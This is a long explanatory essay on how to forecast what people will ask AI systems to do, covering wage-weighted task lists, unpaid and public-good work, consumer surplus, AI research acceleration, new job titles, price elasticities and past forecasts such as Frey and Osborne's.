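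The customers are not typical of all employers either, since they had already chosen to pay OpenAI. Mokski and Sarkar suggest that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but don't capture everything that influences it. A GDPval gain in some field gives a developer a weak reason to expect more use of the new model there, and no reason to change the field's weight in a forecast.

### What workers hope AI will do

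Surveys can show what people would like to hand over to AI, in addition to what usage records show they ask for now. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users, and it linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage records. The last question asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful or to have a career that still mattered. Just over half wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs, and about a third hoped for widely shared gains. Many people evidently gave more than one of these answers.

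A wage-weighted forecast gives every hour of a job the same weight, whether the work is tedious or interesting. If managers ask AI to file expenses before they ask it to coach new colleagues, the forecast will give too little weight to expenses and too much to coaching, even if its overall weight for managers is right.

The records fit this idea but don't prove it. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things. They may dislike handing over management or think AI is bad at it. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, people most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. Experienced workers were especially likely to add building trust and managing people.

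The respondents are also an unusual group. All use Claude, about 30% work in computer and mathematical occupations, and only 12% are women. A hope that AI will remove drudgery also doesn't reveal which tasks people consider drudgery. A forecaster would learn more by showing workers the tasks in their own occupation, as Bick and colleagues did, and asking which ones they would like to give away.

### What a mismatch means

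When AI usage doesn't match the forecast, the forecast may be wrong, or people may not yet be able to use AI in the predicted ways. Usage records reflect current products, prices and users, so a correct forecast about a much more capable system could still match them poorly.

New products can change what people ask AI to do within months. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, requests to make, analyse or find pictures and other media became the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT and reached 7.8% of messages. Many of those users had presumably wanted pictures before April. Among OpenAI's business customers, the number of people using Codex each week in legal roles grew 108-fold between February and the summer, compared with fivefold among engineers. There must have been very few legal users in February, but their growth would have been hard to predict from that month's records.

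People are also asking AI to do longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

Prices and usage limits affect the records too. On paid Claude.ai accounts, people used Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that cheaper models may handle most schoolwork, or students may be more careful to stay within their usage limits. If limits are the reason, cheaper computing would change what students ask for.

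The users will change most of all. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but more than 70% do in only one out of six, and no single task passes 70%. Google's records show a similar pattern. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports that people used Gemini for work in 68% of occupations, but that in the median one of these, only 21% of tasks had enough use to register. Among Anthropic's newest users, 44% of conversations are personal, compared with 38% among those who joined a year earlier. As AI reaches more people, consumer chat may therefore look less like paid work.

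A low ratio is hard to interpret. For example, Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers use AI less than exposure scores predict, and suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills or face compliance and data privacy rules. If the record-keepers in the invented economy had a ratio of 0.6 because their employer forbids them to paste clients' details into a chatbot, we couldn't tell from the ratio whether they wanted the help.

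A high ratio is easier to interpret than a low one. If many people already ask for something, they want it, whatever the forecast implied. The forecast was wrong to give no weight to recipes and homework, which were the subject of 600 conversations, and it will still be wrong when AI is more capable. A low ratio is weaker evidence of an error, because people may be waiting for a better product, a lower price or their employer's permission.

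A forecaster could misuse this caution to explain away every low ratio by pointing to the limits of current AI. To prevent this, the forecaster can write down in advance what is holding a task back and what should happen when that changes. For record-keeping, the forecaster might predict that its share of work requests will rise from 20% towards 36% within two years of employers allowing AI to handle client files. If the share is still 20% two years after employers allow this, even though the AI keeps accurate records at a low price, the forecaster should lower the weight.

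## Adding the problems that wages leave out

In the invented economy, 600 conversations matched no paid work. Adjusting the weights of paid tasks can't account for them, so the missing tasks need their own entries. Because these tasks have no wage, their weights have to come from other evidence, such as time diaries, surveys and government budgets.

The right evidence depends on what the forecast is for. A vaccine may benefit millions of people even if only a few laboratories ever ask an AI for help with it. An estimate of benefits therefore can't simply be added to a forecast of how many requests an AI will receive or how much people will spend on them.

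### Unpaid work at home

Wages miss most cooking, cleaning and family care because people do these things for their own households without pay. Statisticians estimate the value of this work by multiplying hours from time-use surveys by a wage. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which uses a housekeeper's wage, calculated that including household production would have raised GDP by 23% in 2014. The UK's Office for National Statistics, which prices each service separately, valued unpaid household services at £1.24 trillion in 2016, about 63% of GDP. Most of the difference probably comes from the methods, since British people surely don't do nearly three times as much housework as Americans.

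Much of this work is physical. One proposed test of general AI, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. A developer whose general AI does only intellectual work can leave out physical tasks like this one, but should still include tasks such as planning meals, comparing schools, filling in forms and arranging an elderly parent's appointments.

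Suppose 21 million adults in the invented economy each spend 20 minutes a day on household paperwork. That comes to 7 million hours a day, as much time as the economy spends on record-keeping in a seven-hour working day. At $15 an hour, the household paperwork is worth $105 million a day, compared with $140 million for record-keeping and $252 million for software repair. When it is added to the digital work, household paperwork makes up 21% of the total by value and 38% by hours, and software repair's share by value falls from 64% to 51%.

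Another method values an hour of housework at what the person could have earned in that time. A school form then counts for far more when a surgeon fills it in than when a cleaner does, even though the task is the same. Using the hours directly would therefore predict requests better.

### Help people want but would never hire someone for

Wages also leave out help that people would like but find too expensive to buy from a person. Suppose 1,000 tenants are unsure what a clause in their lease means. Ten would pay a lawyer $200 to explain it, 300 would pay $10, and 900 would ask if the answer cost nothing extra. A forecast based on lawyers' pay includes only the ten who would pay $200.

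Economists measure the value of help that wages leave out by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. A tenant who would have paid $30 for an explanation, and gets one at no extra cost, gains $30 of surplus that does not appear in wage data.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI in the US. They used an online choice experiment to measure how much money people would want in return for giving it up for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion for 82 million users over the 12 months of 2024. That is roughly 70% of the total wages of US lawyers. The surplus is probably larger now because many more people use AI.

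To use the estimate in a forecast, the forecaster has to divide it among tasks. Chat records show how often people ask for each kind of help, but a user may value one explanation of a biopsy result more than a hundred recipes. The forecaster could predict spending by asking users which kinds of help they would pay most to keep. To predict the number of requests, it would be more useful to ask how often they would want each kind of help at the price they expect to pay.

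In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create, because they can persuade people and shape their choices. Willingness to pay would then be poor evidence of how much better off people are, but it can still be good evidence of what they will request, since people act on a want wherever it came from.

### Research whose benefits spread beyond the payer

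A company hires researchers for what it expects to gain from their work, but competitors copy successful ideas and later researchers build on them. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in the US between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start from the growth of the whole economy, so they don't have to trace each idea. Suppose a year's research and development (R&D) costs a share s of GDP and permanently raises output by a fraction g. With a discount rate of r, the permanent gain is worth g/r of a year's GDP, so

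benefit per dollar spent = (g / r) / s

With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and R&D spending of 2.7% of GDP, each dollar spent on R&D yields roughly $13 of benefits, assuming that R&D causes all growth in output per person. When Jones and Summers allow for other kinds of investment and the time ideas take to spread, they still find it hard to get the average return below about $4 per dollar.

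Multiplying researchers' wages by 13, or even by 4, would be a mistake in a forecast of requests. A drug company decides how much research to buy based on its own profits, not the benefits to everyone else. The multiplier is useful when a government or charity pays for research on the public's behalf. It is also useful to a developer who wants to build whatever will do the most good, though the return on an extra dollar of research may be lower than the average.

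### Needs without money, and public goods

When people can't afford to pay for help with a problem, that problem barely affects wages. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. They had sought help for only about a quarter of their substantial problems, so they wouldn't take every unmet need to a free AI lawyer. A forecaster can use a survey of needs to decide which problems to add, but a trial of a free service would give better evidence of how many people will ask for help.

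A developer deciding what to build may also want to correct for differences in income. A common method is to assume that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a person with half the income, so $10 for a tenant who earns $20,000 counts as much as $100 for a landlord who earns $200,000. This correction is a judgement about fairness, so it doesn't belong in a forecast of what either of them will spend.

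Public goods are also hard to value from pay. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and people who don't pay are hard to exclude. Weather forecasts are close to being a public good, at least when a government gives them away. In *300 Billion Served* (2009), Jeffrey Lazo, Rebecca Morss and Julie Demuth used a survey to estimate that forecasts were worth $31.5 billion a year to US households, about six times the $5.1 billion they cost to produce. Pay data include meteorologists' salaries but not the benefits of forecasts to the public, such as avoiding rain at a wedding or evacuating in time.

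A forecaster can use public budgets to predict spending on such work and surveys like this one to estimate its benefits. The work may generate very few requests relative to that spending and those benefits. For example, one agency could ask an AI to update a flood model and then use the result to warn a million people.

### Military, criminal and informal demand

Labour statistics cover even some paid work poorly. The US wage survey leaves out the armed forces, and O*NET lists military occupations without collecting task data on them. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024, or 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Defence budgets are therefore a better starting point than wages, although they rarely break the work down into tasks. Much military work, such as logistics, maintenance and personnel records, resembles civilian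 work that O*NET describes.

Wage data leave out crime because criminals don't report it as their occupation. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the proceeds of crime at about 3.6% of world output in 2009. Fraud statistics and AI companies' reports of misuse can show which kinds of criminal request to expect. A developer needs this part of the forecast to decide what the AI should refuse. If the developer added these tasks to an ordinary score of usefulness, an AI would earn points for helping criminals.

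The largest group missing from many payrolls is people who do legal but informal work. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that about 2 billion people, more than 60% of the world's workers, were informally employed, including unregistered street traders and many small farmers. Household surveys can add their work to a forecast based on employers' records.

### Problems no worker could solve

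Some problems have no useful wage because paying a person more wouldn't produce an answer. Estimating a task's value by multiplying hours by hourly pay assumes that somebody can finish it. Nobody knows how long an open mathematics problem would take to solve, and a university that hires a mathematician to work on one pays for the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. People might eventually have solved many of the 372, but no employer could have ordered those results by paying mathematicians the going rate.

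A forecaster can find candidates for this category in lists of open problems and in prizes, which pay for an answer rather than for hours of work. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize problems. Most prizes understate what an answer is worth to science, but they show that somebody wants one. Questions that nobody has asked because they seemed hopeless are harder to list. A forecaster could leave part of the total unassigned for them and admit that its size is a guess.

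Such answers also create more ordinary work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came in a formal version that a computer can check, but somebody has to read any answer without one, and may well ask an AI to help.

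### Does AI research deserve extra weight?

The most disputed gap is AI research, where total pay is small even though individual pay is high. If there were 10,000 AI researchers, each earning $1 million a year, their total pay would be $10 billion, less than a tenth of what US fast food and counter workers earn altogether. If AI research speeds up every other kind of progress, a weight based on total pay could be far too low.

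In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argue against treating research as a special case. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points of this, about a fifth, to public and private R&D. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. Their advice for producing the most economic value is to "automate whatever is being paid the most money in the current economy", which is very close to the paid-work proxy.

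This is consistent with the high returns that Jones and Summers found. Using growth of 0.4% instead of 1.8% in their formula still gives about $3 of benefits per dollar of R&D. Research can return several times its cost and still account for a small part of growth, because countries spend so little on it.

Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 O*NET tasks for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, operating equipment or directing long studies. They argue that by the time an AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. This is a reasonable argument about replacing researchers, but it matters less for forecasting requests, because a scientist can ask an AI to write the grant application and keep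 doing the laboratory work.

#### The replies

One reply is that better AI does better research, which produces still better AI and eventually benefits every other field. Past R&D never included a technology that improved its own researchers, so R&D's modest share of past growth may be a poor guide to its future share.

Erdil and Barnett answer that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. How far this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, a shortage of either input eventually holds back the whole. They have no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In the standard model with that value, if researchers and computing power start with equal weight, even unlimited research effort can speed up progress only about fivefold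 while computing power stays fixed:

maximum speed-up = 2^(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 5

The ceiling would be higher if researchers had more weight than computing power at the start, and an elasticity of 1 or more would remove it. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI could speed up research on chips, which would ease the shortage of computing power.

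The same response argues that AI companies will be their own first customers. They know the work well and have years of internal code to train on. Their researchers are expensive, so even an AI that costs a lot to run can be worth using. Few regulations require a human to do the work, and a failed experiment does less harm than failed surgery. Governments may also put military and chip research ahead of consumer goods because they are competing for power. The response therefore concludes that automating AI research will, more likely than not, matter most. One commenter on it objects to the focus on economic value, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than it would add to output.

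#### OpenAI's November 2026 report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) offers a partial test by describing how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents and how often the agents succeed. According to The Rundown AI's account, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

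The report is strong evidence that AI companies are their own first customers. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, more than three times a US lawyer's mean pay. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). List prices probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI, but the company could otherwise sell some of that capacity. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

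This use is growing so quickly that any weight based on it soon goes out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August, about a quarter of the October figure. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace. Use is also growing outside research. Johnston and colleagues found that between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of tokens generated each month rose more than 50-fold for the median OpenAI researcher and 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role.

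The researchers' requests look less exotic than "AI that builds AI" might suggest. In OpenAI's September report, which sorts agents' output by type of work, a great deal of the output is coding, technical help and monitoring of training runs, and very little is high-level planning. In the November figures that Udinmwen reports, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model. Much of the agents' work resembles what software developers and system administrators already do for pay. Wages may therefore give a fair idea of the kinds of task AI companies will give to AI, even if they badly underestimate how much those companies will use it.

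Evidence that AI speeds up research as a whole is less direct. Hours of agent work and dollars of use measure activity, and a team can run many agents without learning much. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

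METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, comes closer to measuring the speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On clearly defined benchmark tasks, it found that models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but the study wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But an increase of this size is well below the fivefold ceiling, so it doesn't show whether computing power will become the limit. OpenAI also wrote in its September report that computing power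 may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

The tasks that agents complete at work are also much shorter than some forecasts imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. For tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed. A forecaster who relied on the benchmarks would expect researchers to hand over whole projects much sooner than OpenAI's results suggest.

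None of this tests Erdil and Barnett's main claim, that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work. An AI company's researchers can use a lot of AI while its customers gain even more from using it. Comparing the two would require AI companies to publish how much computing power goes to their own research agents and how much to customers, with some estimate of what researchers and customers each gain.

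For now, the forecaster can give AI research a separate entry and base its weight on computing use instead of researchers' wages. Suppose AI companies use 10 units of computing power on research agents for every 90 that customers use. AI research would then make up 10% of the forecast computing use. If the companies' own use doubled twice while customers' use stayed the same, that share would rise to about 31%. A developer whose system will take a year to build should therefore run the forecast with several growth rates.

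## Allowing for the work that AI makes cheap, obsolete or new

Even a forecast that includes unpaid work will go out of date as AI makes some tasks cheap or pointless and creates others, so the forecaster has to adjust the weights for these changes.

### The moving-target objection

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist, thinks this problem defeats the economic definition of AGI. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), he argues that once a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that work "will simply cease to be so economically valuable". People will mostly stop doing it and find something else to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that few people would farm and many would be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. A modern language model sent back to that time would have little economic value, because it couldn't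 milk a cow or harvest wheat.

Farming is the usual example. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that more than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of what those people did. But it would be odd to say that farm machines do most of the economically valuable work, because farming is now a small part of the economy.

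Togelius also finds it preposterous that any technology could be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. This is less convincing, because a general AI, unlike a tractor, might learn a new job as fast as people do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models all work as combinations of very small tasks that never change. Prompt engineering, for example, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what output you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before. In this model, if there is a limit to how complex the tasks can be, AI will eventually do all of them, including the ones in jobs nobody has thought of yet. Otherwise, some work will always be left for people.

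Neither answer helps much with predicting requests. A forecaster in 2015 could have known that a future AI would be able to do every step of prompt engineering and still not have guessed that anyone would want it done.

### Fixing the list to a base year

One way to keep the target from moving is to fix the list of work to a base year, for example by asking whether AI can do most of the work that people were paid for in 2025, weighted by 2025 wages. A commenter called robo defends this approach in a reply to ParrotRobot. Suppose someone in 1800 wants to know how important farm machinery will be, and asks what share of the economy it accounts for in 2025. The share is tiny, as it is for top hats, so the person concludes that neither will matter. Measuring against the work of 1800 instead would show how important farm machinery turned out to be.

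ParrotRobot would rather measure after the economy has adjusted, so that AI has to do more than half of the work people value then. With a fixed list, ordinary software could gradually automate half of 2025's tasks over 50 years, and we would have to say that AGI had arrived although nobody had noticed anything unusual. Robo worries instead that the adjusted measure could miss an enormous change. If AI made all remote work almost free while manual work stayed expensive, remote work would shrink to a small share of the economy.

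Fixing the weights in a base year keeps scores comparable, which is useful for measurement, but outdated weights are a bigger problem in a forecast. An English forecaster who fixed the weights in 1800 would have given farm work a large weight and software none, and the errors would have grown every decade.

Switching to the latest wage data each year would create a different error. Wage data cover only what people are still paid to do, so a task disappears from them once machines take it over completely, even if demand for it has grown. Offices once employed clerks to do arithmetic by hand. Long multiplication would get almost no weight in today's wage data, although computers do far more of it than the clerks did. A developer who kept replacing the list would eventually drop the tasks that AI does most. It is safer to keep the dated list and record each adjustment separately.

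### Displaced, obsolete and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish two effects of technology on the tasks people do. Machines take over some tasks from workers (displacement), and new tasks appear in which people have an advantage (reinstatement). Employment also depends on productivity, since cheaper production can increase demand for the tasks people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 to weaker reinstatement, slower productivity growth, and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing.

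When workers lose a task to AI, people ask a machine for something they used to ask of each other. A forecast of requests should therefore keep displaced tasks on its list and remove only obsolete ones.

An invention can do a task or make it unnecessary. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of new kinds of work in the US, classes patents of both kinds as automation. One, from 1976, is for an automatic mail-processing machine, which does work that somebody still needs done. Another, from 1979, is for a wash-and-wear coat, which presumably made some pressing and dry-cleaning unnecessary. A forecaster can tell the two cases apart by asking whether anyone would still want the task done if it were free.

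#### How much work is new

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its records since 1940. They compared successive editions of the index that census staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms, and discarded new titles that merely reworded old ones. When an unfamiliar title turns up often enough, managers decide whether to add it to the index. The additions include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), wind turbine technician (2010) and cybersecurity analyst (2018).

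The 60% is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people have each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the researchers assume that 30% of its workers have new titles. They could check this for 1940, and the data suggest that the number of workers in new titles rises with the share of new titles, but less than proportionally.

A new title doesn't always mean a new task, either. "Sommelier" entered the index only in 2010, though restaurants had employed sommeliers long before. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, four decades before airplane designers had their own entry. A list of tasks from 1940 would therefore have missed less than 60% of the work of 2018.

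A forecaster can still start from this figure. If new titles had appeared at a steady rate, 60% over 78 years would be about 11% over ten years. A ten-year forecast could therefore leave 11% of the weight unassigned, or 21% if AI doubles the pace. The unassigned share would need to be larger for professional work than for production work, because new titles accounted for 74% of professional employment and 46% of production employment, or about 16% and 8% per decade.

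Patents can also help predict where new work will appear. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations and found that new job titles tended to appear where inventions extended what an occupation could produce, as solar cells did for electricians. Inventions that only replaced workers' tasks did not predict new titles. Demand mattered too, since import competition from China slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it affected. A forecaster might therefore allow for more new tasks in drug design, where AI could lead to new products, than in handling routine calls.

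### What happens when a price falls

AI can change a task's weight without making the task obsolete, simply by making it cheaper. How the weight changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how strongly buyers shift towards whichever kind of work becomes cheaper. Suppose two kinds of work start at the same price and each take half of all spending. If the price of the first then falls to a fraction p of the other's, and the elasticity is σ, the standard model gives

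relative quantity = p^(−σ)

relative spending = p^(1−σ)

where both compare the first kind of work with the other. If AI cuts the first kind's price by 90%, p is 0.1:

| Elasticity | First kind's share of spending | Rise in its quantity relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 91% | 100 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 3.2 times as much of the cheaper work relative to the other kind. Because its price is a tenth of what it was, they spend only 0.32 times as much on it as on the other kind, which is 24% of the total. If total spending stays the same, they buy 4.8 times as much of the cheaper work as before, and 1.5 times as much of the other kind because they spend some of the savings on it.

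Economic value and the number of requests can therefore move in opposite directions. The cheaper work's share of spending halves while demand for it grows almost fivefold. A developer should give this work more weight than before when deciding how many requests the system must handle, and less when forecasting revenue.

Farming resembles the low-elasticity case. Food became much cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so farming's share of the economy fell. Rising incomes also shifted spending towards other things. Illustration may be closer to the high-elasticity case, since people who would have paid for one picture may ask for dozens when each costs a few cents.

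The elasticity also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* generally assumes a value below 1 for its very small tasks, because a finished job needs all of them. A lease, for example, must be both drafted and checked, and extra drafting can't replace checking. Whole services can replace each other more easily, as when a student watches a video instead of paying a tutor. It would therefore be a mistake to apply an elasticity estimated for small tasks to broad kinds of work.

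The formula also describes only people who already buy both kinds of work, so the forecaster still has to add new users separately.

### How past forecasts turned out

#### The phonograph and the telephone

In *The Phonograph and its Future* (1878), an article in the North American Review, Thomas Edison listed what people would do with the phonograph, his new invention. They would dictate letters, listen to books, learn elocution, play music, and keep the voices of dying relatives. He also predicted talking dolls and clocks that called people to lunch. He thought its "main utility" would be letter-writing and other dictation, and designed the standard machine for that purpose.

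Dictation was the use that most resembled an existing paid job. According to Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry*, makers offered the phonograph and its rival, the graphophone, as mechanical replacements for expensive stenographers. But recorded music became a much bigger business. Edison had included music in his list of uses, and even expected musical boxes to sing with a human voice, but he underestimated its importance relative to dictation. This led him to consider the loss of sound quality "non-essential" in practice, which is reasonable for business letters but not for songs.

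Telephone companies made a similar mistake. In a study of American telephone advertising, Fischer (1990) found that promoters expected people to use the telephone as they used the telegraph, but customers used it to socialise despite the industry's resistance. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* describes a 1909 survey in which a telephone company manager classed 30% of calls as "idle gossip". These calls lasted 7.5 minutes on average. If the other calls averaged two minutes, gossip would have taken up more than 60% of phone time.

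The manager had good usage data but disapproved of what they showed. According to the University of Houston, telephone companies didn't understand what people wanted from the telephone until the 1920s. A developer who dismisses personal conversations with a chatbot as a distraction from its real purpose could make the same mistake.

In both cases, the forecasters correctly predicted that businesses would pay but misjudged how large the business uses would be compared with the rest. These stories show one way a forecast based on paid work can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because people retell them for their surprising outcomes.

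#### Frey and Osborne's automation risks

The economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne published a much more systematic forecast in 2013, which put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, explain how they arrived at this figure:

1. With a group of machine-learning experts, they judged whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations.
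2. They fitted a statistical model to relate these judgements to nine characteristics of the occupations in O*NET, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity.
3. They used the model to give 702 occupations a probability of automation, and called 0.7 or more "high risk".

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's reconstruction, 64% of jobs are at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, but only 31% are with a cut-off of 0.9. Coelli and Borland also question some of the original judgements. For example, the experts labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although much of their work is interpreting records and giving advice.

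Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what computers could do, not predicting how many jobs employers would automate. Growth in a high-risk occupation therefore doesn't prove them wrong. But if their probabilities are useful for forecasting, they should have some relation to later changes in employment.

Coelli and Borland found a weak relation between these probabilities and employment growth. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The probabilities by themselves explained about 2% of the variation in growth between occupations. They did not detectably improve on an older method that classifies work as routine or non-routine and as manual or mental. Employment in routine mental work, such as office administration and sales, grew by about 1%, while employment in the other groups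 grew by 11% or 12%.

A later test, by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, covers 2019 to 2024:

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in annual wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk occupations did best on average, as the forecast would suggest, but results varied enormously within the groups. The high-risk group had the largest fall, 51% for telemarketers, and the largest rise, 131% for models. Each occupation counts equally in the averages, however few people it employs. Without models, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average.

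The 70 occupations are also an unusual sample. They come from Tomlinson and colleagues' lists of the jobs to which AI was most and least applicable, so most ordinary jobs are missing. Broady and colleagues warn that the pandemic and shifts in particular industries affected the results, and that the results don't prove AI caused any of the changes. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do much freelance work to a standard clients would accept.

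For a forecaster who weights tasks by wages, changes in pay matter as much as changes in employment. If an occupation matched the high-risk averages, with 3% fewer workers and 26% higher pay, its wage bill would have grown by about 22%, compared with about 32% for one that matched the low-risk averages. The ratio between the two would have changed by only about 7% in five years, so a list from 2019 would still have been usable in 2024 for broad groups of occupations, though badly out of date for telemarketing.

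#### Groups are easier to forecast than occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found the same pattern when it examined 27 occupations that writers on automation often cite as at risk. In the ten where AI and robots, rather than older computer technology, were the main threat, employment rose 13% between 2008 and 2019, from 13.3 million to 15.1 million, compared with 8% for all jobs. The Bureau points out that cheaper services can attract more customers, that the population grows, and that employers often give workers different tasks instead of dismissing them.

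The Bureau's forecasts were accurate for the group as a whole but poor for many of the occupations in it. The Bureau projected that employment in the cited occupations would grow by 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5%. But the Bureau expected the number of interpreters and translators to rise by 22%, and it rose by 49%. It expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3%, and it fell by 41%. Only 15% of all occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about the combined weight of office work than about the separate weights of programming and translation.

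Even a perfect employment forecast would not fully predict what people will ask an AI to do. Broady and colleagues found that the number of interpreters and translators fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, yet people surely asked machines for far more translation over the same period. A forecaster who gave translation less weight because translators were losing work would have predicted those requests less accurately.

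### Writing the forecast as scenarios

The forecaster can't know how far prices will fall or how buyers will respond, so it is better to publish several sets of weights, one for each scenario. Each scenario should give a date and state which tasks AI makes cheaper and by how much, the elasticity of demand it assumes, which tasks become obsolete, and how much weight is left for new work.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* suggests four possible paces of automation. AI might automate a constant fraction of tasks in each period, as technology has in the past, or automate all tasks within 20 years, or within five. It might also automate many tasks in an early burst, perhaps in office work, and then progress slowly on a long tail of harder ones. The pace determines which prices have fallen by the date of the forecast.

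Suppose the forecaster starts from the invented economy's wage weights of 64% for software repair and 36% for record-keeping, looks ten years ahead and expects neither to become obsolete. Three scenarios for spending might be:

| Scenario | Software repair | Record-keeping | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative prices don't change | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Software repair becomes 90% cheaper relative to record-keeping; elasticity 0.5 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
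| Software repair becomes 90% cheaper relative to record-keeping; elasticity 2 | 75% | 4% | 21% |

The forecaster first sets aside the reserve for new work, using the faster pace when AI makes software repair cheap. The forecaster then divides the rest with the price formula.

A developer who cares about the number of requests should prepare for software repair, because its quantity relative to record-keeping stays the same or rises in all three scenarios. The decision is harder for a developer who cares about revenue, since record-keeping could be half of all spending or almost none of it.

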